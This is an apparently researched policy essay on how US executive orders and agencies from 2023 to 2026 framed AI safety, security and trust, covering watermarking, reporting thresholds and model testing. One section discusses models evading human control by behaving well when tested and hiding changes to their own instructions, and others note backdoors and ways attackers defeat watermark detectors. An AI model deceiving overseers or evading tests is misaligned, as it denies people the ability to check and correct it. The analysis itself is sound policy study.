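Marks can even discredit genuine pictures. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to change one unimportant detail in a real photograph. The tool then adds an accurate record that AI altered part of the image. A good checker would show where the edit was, but a crude one would report only that AI was involved, and a mayor who wanted to deny that the high street had flooded could cite that result. An attacker can also make a fake look genuine by taking a screenshot of it and signing the screenshot as a camera photograph with a stolen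 certificate.

The companies promised "robust" mechanisms, but the White House did not specify what the mechanisms had to withstand. Current methods can cope with many careless users, but Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints even when companies implement them well.

### The state of marking in 2025 and 2026

Companies have increasingly combined the two methods. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* announced that the company would add SynthID watermarks to its images through a partnership with Google, alongside C2PA records. OpenAI explains in a help page that a watermark may survive a screenshot better, while the record can hold more information. Its public checking tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but detects only surviving signals associated with OpenAI's own products. The tool is close to what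 companies promised in 2023.

Google took longer to open its detector to everyone. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone site for checking content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. Previously only partners could use the detector, according to *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet UNIAN that relays coverage by The Independent. UNIAN also reports that Google has marked over 180 billion images and videos, and that OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao support the technology. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that it would work with Apple's models "soon".

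Google may have had a good reason to restrict the detector at first. If a detector is public, an attacker can alter a picture slightly, check it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public.

In 2025 the coalition behind the C2PA standard began certifying products that follow it. Version 2.3 distinguishes between records signed in more and less secure settings, which matters because attackers can tamper with a camera more easily than with a company's data centre. Cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon, as well as Google's Pixel 10 phone, now support the standard, so photographers can use it to vouch for real pictures.

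The weakest part is what viewers see. Young and colleagues show how several platforms treated the same labelled, AI-generated image. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared only if the person posting the image disclosed that AI had made it. Someone posting a fake image of a flood is unlikely to do that.

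Some governments have since required marking by law. Under California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, AI providers would have to add hidden disclosures and offer a public detection tool from August 2026. Large platforms would have to preserve and display provenance data from January 2027. Where technically feasible, the disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard the Microsoft team considers unachievable.

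The EU's AI Act also covers text, which the 2023 marking promise left out. UNIAN reports that OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT's answers only for users in the EU, which suggests that the law influenced the decision more than any voluntary promise did. The companies meant the 2023 promise to last until regulation replaced it, but they didn't specify whose regulations would count, so it is unclear whether laws like the AI Act end it.

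### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people hold, and trustworthiness is the quality that would justify it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that public debate pays too much attention to trust and too little to trustworthiness. Nobody can produce trust directly, she said, because the other party decides whether to give it. Trust benefits the people who give it only when it is well placed. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernie Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles.

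Polls therefore show little about who deserves trust. To judge that, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in a particular matter. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called simply having more trust "a stupid aim" and said she wanted more trust in the trustworthy.

The White House's heading could refer to winning trust or to deserving it. A company can win trust with good advertising, but "earning" it suggests that the company should also deserve it. The four promises differ in how far they require this.

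Marking mainly helps people judge pictures, and only indirectly helps them judge companies. A valid record on a newspaper's photograph gives a reader evidence of who vouches for it, so she can decide whether that signer deserves trust. This helps only if she sees and understands the record. Labels can also make people too confident in unlabelled fakes. Young and colleagues describe a similar problem with software that estimates whether an image is synthetic. As the software improves, people become more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

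Reporting is the promise closest to what O'Neill had in mind. She thought a system of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give the public evidence it can use. The 2023 reports gave companies little reason to behave well, because no outsider had to check them and there was no set penalty for a poor one. They did better at providing usable evidence, at least to experts, but most chatbot users can't assess the results of adversarial testing. O'Neill gave the example of patients who sign medical consent forms without understanding them. The signature protects the doctor from liability but doesn't help the patient decide whether to trust the doctor.

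A good report might also reduce trust. If a company discloses that its model often invents court cases, lawyers should stop relying on it for legal research. O'Neill would presumably count that as a success because the lawyers' trust would be better placed, but an official who wanted people to feel more positive about AI might not.

Research on bias and privacy can make a system more trustworthy, but only if the company acts on the findings. The companies didn't promise to act on them or publish them, so outsiders may get no new evidence.

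The promise on cancer and climate mostly serves trust. O'Neill observed that she might trust her most talkative friend to keep a conversation going but not to keep a secret. Similarly, a company whose software detects tumours early hasn't shown that its chatbot protects private conversations, although its reputation may benefit as if it had. The pledge to help citizens understand AI's limits is an exception, since it could help people decide when not to rely on AI.

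### Trustworthy, trust and transparent

In the July document, the White House used "trustworthy" in the title, "trust" for the third principle and "transparent" in the list of promises. These words have different meanings and would justify different promises.

Calling an AI "trustworthy" is a judgement about the system, and in the broad sense of Trump's 2020 order, that judgement depends on whether it is safe and secure as well as honest or fair. If the White House had taken the title literally, it could have put the testing and security promises under this heading too.

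"Trust" describes the public's attitude, so pollsters can measure it and a company can increase it without changing its product. Companies can therefore satisfy it with good works more easily than they can safety or security, and it is the only one of the three that comfortably covers the promise to help with cancer and climate change.

"Transparent" describes how companies develop AI. It is the easiest of the terms for outsiders to check, since they can see whether a company has published a report or labelled an image, but it is also the narrowest. The marking and reporting promises fit it well, while research fits only if the company publishes the results. A company can also be transparent about a dangerous product, so transparency doesn't guarantee quality.

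In the title of the October order, the White House used "trustworthy" rather than "trust", which is more ambitious but harder to check. It probably didn't intend to weaken anything, because it had used the two words almost interchangeably since July.

### Was trust a heading for leftovers?

A critic could argue that the drafters used trust for whatever didn't fit under safety or security. Worker training and climate change research have little to do with either. Some of the contents seem to belong under the other headings. The research promise includes "advancing AI safety research", and the last promise includes fighting cyber threats. Bias appears under both safety and trust. If the critic is right, dropping the word "trust" would not remove any single coherent policy.

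This is persuasive for the research promise and the last promise, but not for reporting, which lets outsiders check some of the others. The testing promise relies on the public reports companies make under the reporting promise. The White House's introduction to the July text counted making assessment results public as part of safety. Without the reports, the public would have to take a company's word that it had tested a model for biological risks.

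Reporting does less for security. The fact sheet said the reports would cover "security risks", but the list of contents that companies agreed to doesn't include how they protect model weights or detect insider threats. Publishing those details could help a thief, so checking them would require an auditor with confidential access, which the companies didn't promise to give.

Even for safety, a company writes its own report and chooses what to emphasise. O'Neill warned that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, so self-reporting is weakest where the public most needs it. A report can still expose a company to contradiction, a risk it would avoid by publishing nothing. If the company writes that its model refuses to help with weapons, and outside researchers quickly get the model to help, the claim is on record.

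## How Executive Order 14110 rearranged the three ideas

Three months after the three headings appeared, Biden's 2023 order dropped them but kept the full formula in its title. The order combined safety and security in one section and spread the promises about trust across the document, without giving trust its own section.

### A title that doesn't match the text

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has 13 sections. Section 2 sets out eight principles for agencies. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure", and the others concern innovation and competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Sections 4 to 11 cover the same eight subjects in the same order. Safety and security share one of these sections, and none is about trust.

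This arrangement is closer to Trump's 2020 order, which also put safety and security in one principle, than to the July commitments. In the 2023 order, however, only the title suggests that the eight subjects together make AI trustworthy.

In the body of the order, the full formula appears only in section 4.1(a), which sets tasks for NIST. It is used five times there, once as nouns ("safety, security, and trustworthiness"). Elsewhere the drafters used other combinations. The National Science Foundation was to promote "safe, responsible, fair, privacy-protecting, and trustworthy" systems, and the State Department "safe, responsible, and rights-affirming" AI abroad, both without "secure". In the principle on civil rights, Biden argued that only accountability for discrimination would let Americans "trust AI to advance civil rights".

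The order also leaves all three words undefined, although section 3 defines "omics", "self-healing network" and "Open RAN", a standard for mobile phone networks. The closest thing to a definition is a sentence in the first principle about what testing should achieve. Systems should work as intended, resist misuse and dangerous modification, be "ethically developed and operated in a secure manner", and comply with federal law. Working as intended is a matter of safety, and resisting misuse is a matter of security. Ethics and legal compliance fit better under trustworthiness, but the drafters put them under "safe and secure" too.

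The missing definitions probably caused agencies little trouble while the order was in force. Each task had its own description, and most had a deadline, so an official at NIST could write a testing guideline without deciding whether it was about safety or security.

### Safety and security in one section

Section 4, "Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology", has eight parts. The heading gives safety and security equal weight, but most of the content concerns people who would misuse or attack AI.

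In July the White House had put biological risks under safety. The October order instead listed biotechnology among AI's "most pressing security risks", beside cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. To understand and reduce "AI security risks", it required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce material useful for nuclear, chemical or biological threats. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board with members from companies, universities and government. The board was to advise on "security, resilience, and incident response" in critical infrastructure, and its duties did not mention safety.

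Section 4.4 deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one of its measures covers the sale of genetic material. A person who gets instructions for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs this material, which some companies make to order. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening both the orders and the customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy only from suppliers that follow the framework. Screening could stop a buyer whichever AI model they had used, including one with no safeguards.

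Section 4.6 concerns models whose weights anyone can download, which Paul Scharre of CNAS had called a "gaping hole" in the July fact sheet. It only gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to Biden on the models' benefits and risks, with recommendations. The section cites both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards". This was a modest response, but the July promises had not included a consultation.

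The order went further on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Homeland Security had 180 days to work NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into its guidelines for operators. The national security adviser and the budget director then had 240 days to coordinate steps to make some or all of the guidelines compulsory. If Homeland Security took the full 180 days, the second deadline fell on 23 December 2024, four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

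Some of section 4 does concern safety in the sense of faults and behaviour. Agencies had to assess whether AI made infrastructure more vulnerable to attacks and to "critical failures", which would include a grid controller misreading a sensor and shutting down a substation. The order's definition of red-teaming includes unforeseen behaviour. Section 4.2 has "safe" in its heading and requires companies to report how they meet "safety objectives". Even so, replacing "safety and security" with "security" throughout section 4 would have changed few of its tasks.

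### Where the July measures went

The table compares the July headings with the places where the drafters put the same subjects in October.

| Measure | July heading | Place in the order | What the order required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Safety | Sections 4.1 and 4.2 | NIST writes guidelines; developers report results to the government |
| Protecting model weights | Security | Section 4.2 | Developers report who holds the weights and how they protect them |
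| Rewards for reporting flaws | Security | None | Nothing |
| Watermarking and provenance | Trust | Section 4.5 | Commerce studies methods and writes guidance |
| Bias | Safety and trust | Mainly section 7, on civil rights | Agencies apply existing discrimination law to AI |
| Privacy | Trust | Section 9, on privacy | Agencies review their own data practices and fund research |
| Public reporting | Trust | None for companies | Developers report to the government instead |
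| AI for social challenges, and training | Trust | Mainly sections 5 and 6 | Agencies fund research, pilots and training |

Watermarking changed most in meaning. In July it was a way for companies to earn the public's trust, but the October order put it in the section on safety and security, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The White House fact sheet published with the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described the aim as protecting Americans from "AI-enabled fraud and deception". The new placement is defensible because that aim involves an adversary who makes the fakes. The July heading might still seem more natural to someone who only wants to know whether a photograph is real.

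The order also covered more kinds of content than the July promise. Its definitions of synthetic content and watermarking include text, which the companies had left out. Commerce also had to look at ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. But the order didn't require any company to mark its content. Commerce had 240 days to report on existing methods, then 180 days to write guidance, and the budget office had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own content. If each office took its full time, the last step would have been due in June 2025, five months after the revocation. That step, meant to strengthen "public confidence" in official government content, was the order's clearest provision about trust.

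The companies had promised to test their models for bias and to do research on it, which treats bias as a property of a model. Section 7 of the order instead deals mostly with the people who use AI to make decisions. The Labor Department had to write guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software can break the Fair Housing Act. The Attorney General had to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting. Agencies that pay benefits had to consider whether people could appeal an automated denial to a human.

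In the earlier example of a biased CV-ranking model, the July promises applied to the developer. Section 7 instead directed the government to remind the employer that discrimination is illegal whether or not software is involved. Unlike the promises, this approach relied on binding law, but section 7 placed no duty on a developer who sold the same biased model to a hundred employers. The section on safety still covered bias to some extent, because the order's definition of red-teaming includes discriminatory outputs.

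The order's privacy section was mainly about the government, whereas the earlier promise had been about companies' research. The budget office had to find out what personal data agencies bought from brokers and how they handled it. NIST had a year to write guidelines on differential privacy, techniques for publishing facts about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about one member. A hospital could use these techniques to publish how many patients have diabetes without revealing whether a particular neighbour has it. Biden called on Congress to pass a privacy law that would set rules for companies.

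The order didn't require companies to report publicly, which had been the strongest of the trust promises. Under the July promise, a company would publish a summary of its tests. Under section 4.2, it would send results to the government instead. Officials could see details that would be dangerous to publish, which is useful if the results concern nerve agents. Researchers and customers gained nothing, because the section doesn't require the government to publish what it receives. The order did ask agencies to report publicly on whether they followed the rules for their own use of AI.

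### Ordinary safety, outside section 4

Much of what a layman would call AI safety is in the order's later sections. Section 8 required the Department of Health and Human Services to set up an "AI safety program" within a year. The program was to develop a common way of identifying clinical errors caused by AI, plan a central record of incidents that harmed patients, and make recommendations based on them. An AI tool that recommends the wrong dose to a hospital patient would fall under this program rather than section 4. The department also had to plan for monitoring AI tools after hospitals started using them. The Transportation Department had to get advice on the safe use of AI in transport, and the Education Department had to produce resources on safe use in schools.

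Section 10, on the government's own software, required the budget office to set minimum practices for uses of AI that affect "people's rights or safety", including checks on data quality, notice that AI is in use, monitoring, and a way to get a human decision. The drafters paired safety with rights here, as the administration had in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but with security in section 4. "Safety" therefore referred mainly to weapons and cyberattacks in section 4 and to wrong diagnoses or unfair denials in section 10.

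### What section 4.2 required of companies

Section 4.2, "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", contains the main duties on companies. It relies on the Defense Production Act, and the drafters described its purpose in terms that fit that statute, as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. This wording treats AI as a supply the country depends on, like steel or ammunition, so the government needs to know that it works and that nobody has tampered with it. This may be why the heading uses "reliable" instead of "secure", the word in the order's title.

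The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. The duty applied to companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intention to do so. They had to keep the government informed about three matters:

- **Training.** Companies had to report current and planned training and how they protected it, physically and electronically, against "sophisticated threats". An attacker who slips altered data into training could plant a flaw that appears only months later.
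- **Weights.** Companies had to report who owned and held the weights and what they did to protect them. The July promise was a promise to protect weights, while the order only required companies to describe their protection. A company with poor locks would comply by reporting that it had poor locks.
- **Red-team results.** Companies had to report how their models performed in tests based on NIST's guidance, and what they had done to fix problems.

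NIST had until 26 July 2024 to write that guidance, six months after the reports were due to begin. Until then, the order required companies to share the results of tests for whether their models could help non-state groups with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate themselves. This list closely follows the five areas that companies had voluntarily promised to test in July 2023, but it leaves out chemical and radiological weapons, as well as bias and discrimination.

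The drafters did not explain the omission in the order. Lawyers may have doubted that the Defense Production Act could support a demand for bias tests, because a biased chatbot is hard to present as a threat to national defence. The drafters may also have thought that section 7 dealt with bias well enough.

The reporting duty was weaker than the White House made it sound. According to the fact sheet, companies would have to share the results of "all red-team safety tests", and the measures would ensure that systems were "safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public". The interim rule required results only from tests "that the company has conducted" in the listed areas, so a company that ran no tests had no results to report. Section 4.2 also gave officials no power to block a release. A developer that reported its model could help a beginner make a pathogen could still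 have released it without breaking section 4.2. The government would have known about the risk and could have looked for another power to use.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose regulations covering foreign customers of US cloud-computing companies. If a foreign person used a provider's machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, the provider would have to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to supply the same information, so that customers could not avoid the rule by buying through them.

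### The thresholds

A developer can't know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it, so a reporting duty triggered by dangerous abilities would often start too late. The drafters used computing power as a stand-in for those abilities. Training consists of an enormous number of simple calculations, called operations, and a company can estimate the total in advance from its chips and training schedule.

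Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, companies had to report:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros)
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory do 10^20 operations per second for training AI

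Suppose a company plans to train a chatbot on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. The cluster's theoretical maximum is 2 × 10^19 operations per second. That is a fifth of the cluster threshold, so the company doesn't have to report the cluster.

Whether the company has to report the model depends on how long it trains. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of the maximum, or 8 × 10^18 operations per second. That is about 6.9 × 10^23 operations a day. The total is 6.2 × 10^25 after 90 days, which is below the threshold, and passes 10^26 during the 145th day. A company that planned a 150-day run would have to report from the start, because the duty covers planned training.

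The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. The same cluster would pass it in about three and a half hours, and a university group with 100 such chips would take 29 days. The lower threshold covered specialised models that the July commitments had probably missed. A model trained only on DNA may be neither large nor general enough to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the interim threshold applied to "any model" above the number, so its developer would have been wise to report it.

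A cluster running at the threshold speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. At 40% of that speed, it would take 29 days. The cluster rule therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model within about a month, whether or not anyone had announced such a model. A company could avoid the cluster rule by dividing its chips between two distant data centres, each below the limit, but a model trained across both would still be subject to the model threshold.

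Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. A very large model that mainly translates novels would have to be reported, while a smaller one unusually good at finding software flaws would not. The measure also becomes less useful over time, because better algorithms achieve the same performance with less computing. If the amount needed kept halving about every eight months, as it did up to 2023, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Biden signed the order would have taken about an eighth as many two years later, and its developer would no longer have had to report it. The order partly allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

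The order also has smaller gaps. It counts every integer or floating-point operation equally, although chips usually do less precise calculations faster, so a cluster's "theoretical maximum" depends on which kind the owner counts. It also doesn't specify whether later fine-tuning adds to a model's total. Either gap could affect whether a company near the reporting threshold had to report.

Officials could check the threshold without testing anything, and most companies could tell immediately that it didn't apply to them. A rule based only on abilities would have required agreement on how to measure those abilities, and NIST hadn't yet written its guidance.

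### Evasion of human control

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model gives examples of dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

"Dual-use" usually describes a product with both civilian and military uses, such as a chemical used in both fertiliser and explosives. Evading human control isn't a military use. The most natural reading is that the model itself does the evading, for example by behaving well when it detects a test and differently afterwards, or by hiding from an engineer that it has changed its own instructions. The wording could also cover a person who uses a model to escape oversight, such as a trader who has it disguise forbidden transactions, but "human control" suggests that the drafters had the model in mind.

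On that reading, no human adversary is needed, so this is a safety problem in the sense of harm from a system's own behaviour. The drafters listed it among threats to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", and evidently considered a model that deceives its operators serious enough to include with nerve agents and cyberattacks. Even an official who cared only about national security would have had a reason to look for such deception, since an army can't rely on software that hides what it is doing.

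The rest of the order does little to follow up on the example of loss of control. Section 4.3 covers cyber risks and section 4.4 covers weapons, but no part of section 4 is devoted to loss of control. The interim list of tests includes self-replication, which is related to loss of control, but it omits deception. The Energy Department's tools were to cover weapons, infrastructure and energy. The order left NIST free to include deception in its guidelines on dual-use models, because it asked for guidance on their "safety, security, and trustworthiness" without restricting the topics.

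The definition of a dual-use model also excludes many ordinary safety problems. "National public health or safety" refers to harm on a national scale, so a chatbot that gives one child the wrong dose doesn't qualify, and neither does a model that ranks CVs unfairly. A model counts as dual-use only if it performs well at a seriously dangerous task or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A model that causes many accidents because it performs badly at everything would fall outside the definition, however many people used it.

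### The formula after October 2023

In the week that Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced a new body within NIST to carry out some of the work. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) tasked it with leading the government's efforts on "AI safety and trust", especially by evaluating the most advanced models. Its work would include standards for security and for authenticating AI-generated content. "Safety" in the institute's name therefore covered all three July headings. A year later the department again used all three nouns, describing guidance meant to improve the "safety, security and trustworthiness" of AI systems.

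The same announcement credited Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo with helping to shape principles and a code of conduct that the G7 group of large democracies had published that week. The administration had promised to work with allies on such a code in its introduction to the July commitments. Section 11 of the order directed the State Department to encourage other countries to support voluntary commitments like the American ones.

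The formula reached the United Nations on 21 March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) without a vote. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) notes that it was the Assembly's first resolution on AI and had more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution aimed to speed up progress on the UN's development goals for 2030. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, highlighted its aim of narrowing the digital divide between countries and its call to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. Here the formula concerned access and rights more than weapons.

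Seven months later the White House used the phrase for almost the opposite purpose. Section 4.8 of the order had called for a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence, and Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. The full title of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also includes "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of AI. According to a law firm's summary, Alston & Bird's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*, the first objective was to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", partly by bringing AI experts to the United States. Another law firm's summary, Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024), reports that the memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's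 main point of contact with private developers. This gave the institute a formal role in national security policy three months before Biden left office.

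## What was revoked, kept and renamed after January 2025

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order in full through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). It rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, a later order that rescinded more.

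The revocation also ended the order's security provisions. Commerce no longer had to make companies report how they protected their model weights. The Energy Department no longer had to build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and Homeland Security no longer had to work NIST's framework into guidelines for power grids and water systems. The president could have revoked individual sections if he had objected only to those on safety. Any security work that exists today therefore either continued on some other basis or stopped until officials restarted it.

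### What a revocation leaves behind

Revoking an order cancels its instructions but not what agencies have already done under them. A guideline published by NIST stays in force as guidance until NIST withdraws it, and a condition that a research agency has written into its grants also remains. Trump addressed these existing actions in Executive Order 14179, three days after the revocation (Federal Register, 2025).

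President Trump told his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. If they found that an action conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way, the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it as far as the law allowed. Some actions take months to undo, so agencies had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. For example, if the reviewers had objected to a rule that laboratories may buy genetic material only from suppliers that screen their customers, a laboratory could have received a waiver before its funder rewrote the rule.

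The new policy was to keep and extend America's lead in AI over the rest of the world. The order gives three purposes for this: national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. The reviewers only had to ask whether a measure fitted that policy, not whether it concerned safety or security. In practice this favours security. Testing models for their ability to launch cyberattacks serves national security, which the policy names as a purpose. Someone defending a guideline on biased tenant screening would have to argue that fair treatment helps people flourish, and the reviewers could still see the guideline as an obstacle.

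Under Biden, the Office of Management and Budget had set rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI in two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise them "as necessary" to fit the new policy, but did not ask it to withdraw them.

Trump also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days, and the White House published one in July 2025. One of the plan's recommendations, on responding to AI incidents, led to new federal guidance on loss of control more than a year later.

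### The institute loses a word

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, dated 3 June 2025, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The statement uses "safety" twice, both times in the institute's old name, and doesn't use "trust" at all.

Lutnick's explanation for removing "safety" from the centre's name is odd, because he complained about the misuse of national security and not about safety. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In the same quotation, he kept national security as the centre's own standard, promising that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

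The centre kept much of the institute's job. It remained inside NIST and would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, a role that the October 2024 national security memorandum had given the institute. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's White House had listed tests for all three under safety in July 2023.

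"Demonstrable" sets a vague limit. A tester can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by having it find some. In mid-2025 it was much harder to demonstrate that a model might one day escape its operators, so an official could have used the word to put off work on loss of control. Bias is easy to demonstrate with two CVs that differ only in the name, but it fell outside the centre's evaluations because they cover only risks to national security.

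Some of the work was new, or at least newly prominent. The centre would compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the latter. A backdoor is a hidden flaw planted so that a system misbehaves on a secret signal. The 2023 order had also addressed models that deceive people, whoever built them. Lutnick's version focused on foreign models, with a hostile government as the likely culprit, which shifted attention from a system's behaviour to the adversary behind it. The centre would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

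When Commerce set up the institute in 2023, its tasks included standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which the 2025 statement doesn't mention.

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term means the same as the old one for now and the order changes no statute. The order also doesn't require agencies to alter older documents. In November 2026 a PBS News headline still called the centre the "U.S. center for AI safety" (*AP sources*, 2026), seventeen months after Lutnick took "safety" out of its name.

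### Testing for weapons and hacking

The clearest continuity is in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024. It brought in staff from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health to develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the subjects as nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, and cyber risks, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

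The taskforce continued after the administration ended and the institute was renamed. In a May 2026 note on the original announcement, NIST said that the group had continued to expand under CAISI and had members from more than ten agencies. The rest of the page is unchanged and still includes a quotation from Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, about "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation."

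The taskforce matters most for nuclear and radiological risks, which Lutnick's list of examples leaves out. The list begins with "such as", so the omission may not mean much. He may have left them out because the centre leads unclassified evaluations, and testing whether a model understands bomb design would soon involve classified information. His statement alone doesn't show that testing for nuclear risks has stopped.

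It is less clear how much testing is done. NIST's note shows that the taskforce has more members, but not how many models they have tested. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026 carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación. The centre's director lost his job in April 2026, days after getting it, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also run the centre since then. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, described the centre as "a bit player" in the current debates.

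### The 2026 order

Trump returned to testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", sets up a procedure with several steps, all within 60 days.

The government first develops a classified benchmark of models' abilities in hacking and cyber defence. Officials then set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

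A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would count. If it would, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners might be a bank's security team or the maker of a widely used operating system, which could use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals get something similar.

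Officials can start testing a new model at most 30 days before a company's partners get it, and there is no minimum. If the partners are due to get the model on 31 March, testing could start on 1 March or only on 30 March. The public would get the model later, or never. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* both described the 30 days as coming before release, without mentioning the partners who get the model first.

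All of it is voluntary. The order also rules out reading section 3 as permission for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still create a licence, and a president could look for the power elsewhere, but officials can't use this section to require one. If the NSA found that a model could break into a regional hospital network, the company could still release it. Biden's order gave officials no power to block a release either, but it required companies to report.

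The two orders also use different criteria for which models are covered. Biden's interim rule used computing power, which a company could calculate for itself. Trump's order uses a threshold based on ability, which officials set through a classified process, so a company has to ask whether its model is covered. An ability threshold lets the government cover small but dangerous models that the 2023 computing threshold would have missed. But the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that gives excellent advice on growing pathogens but hacks poorly would not be covered.

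The choice of agencies fits this. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work with their parent departments, while Commerce is only consulted, through the head of NIST. The order doesn't name CAISI, although Lutnick had made it industry's main contact for testing a year earlier.

The rest of the order is mostly about defending computer systems. Treasury was to form a clearinghouse, also voluntary for companies, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This replaces Biden's plan for guidelines, possibly compulsory, that would have covered far more than hacking.

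Accounts of the June order differed. Cameron called it a drastic shift in the administration's stance, which is fair if the comparison is with January 2025. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because, CBS News reported, he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, described the order as seemingly a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. The order's text supports the law firm's reading, since Trump presented it as protection against "external threats" and theft and didn't admit that the 2025 policy had been a mistake.

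### The framework nobody can read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August 2026, and the White House met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the framework as a way to test hacking capabilities and noted that it came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies.

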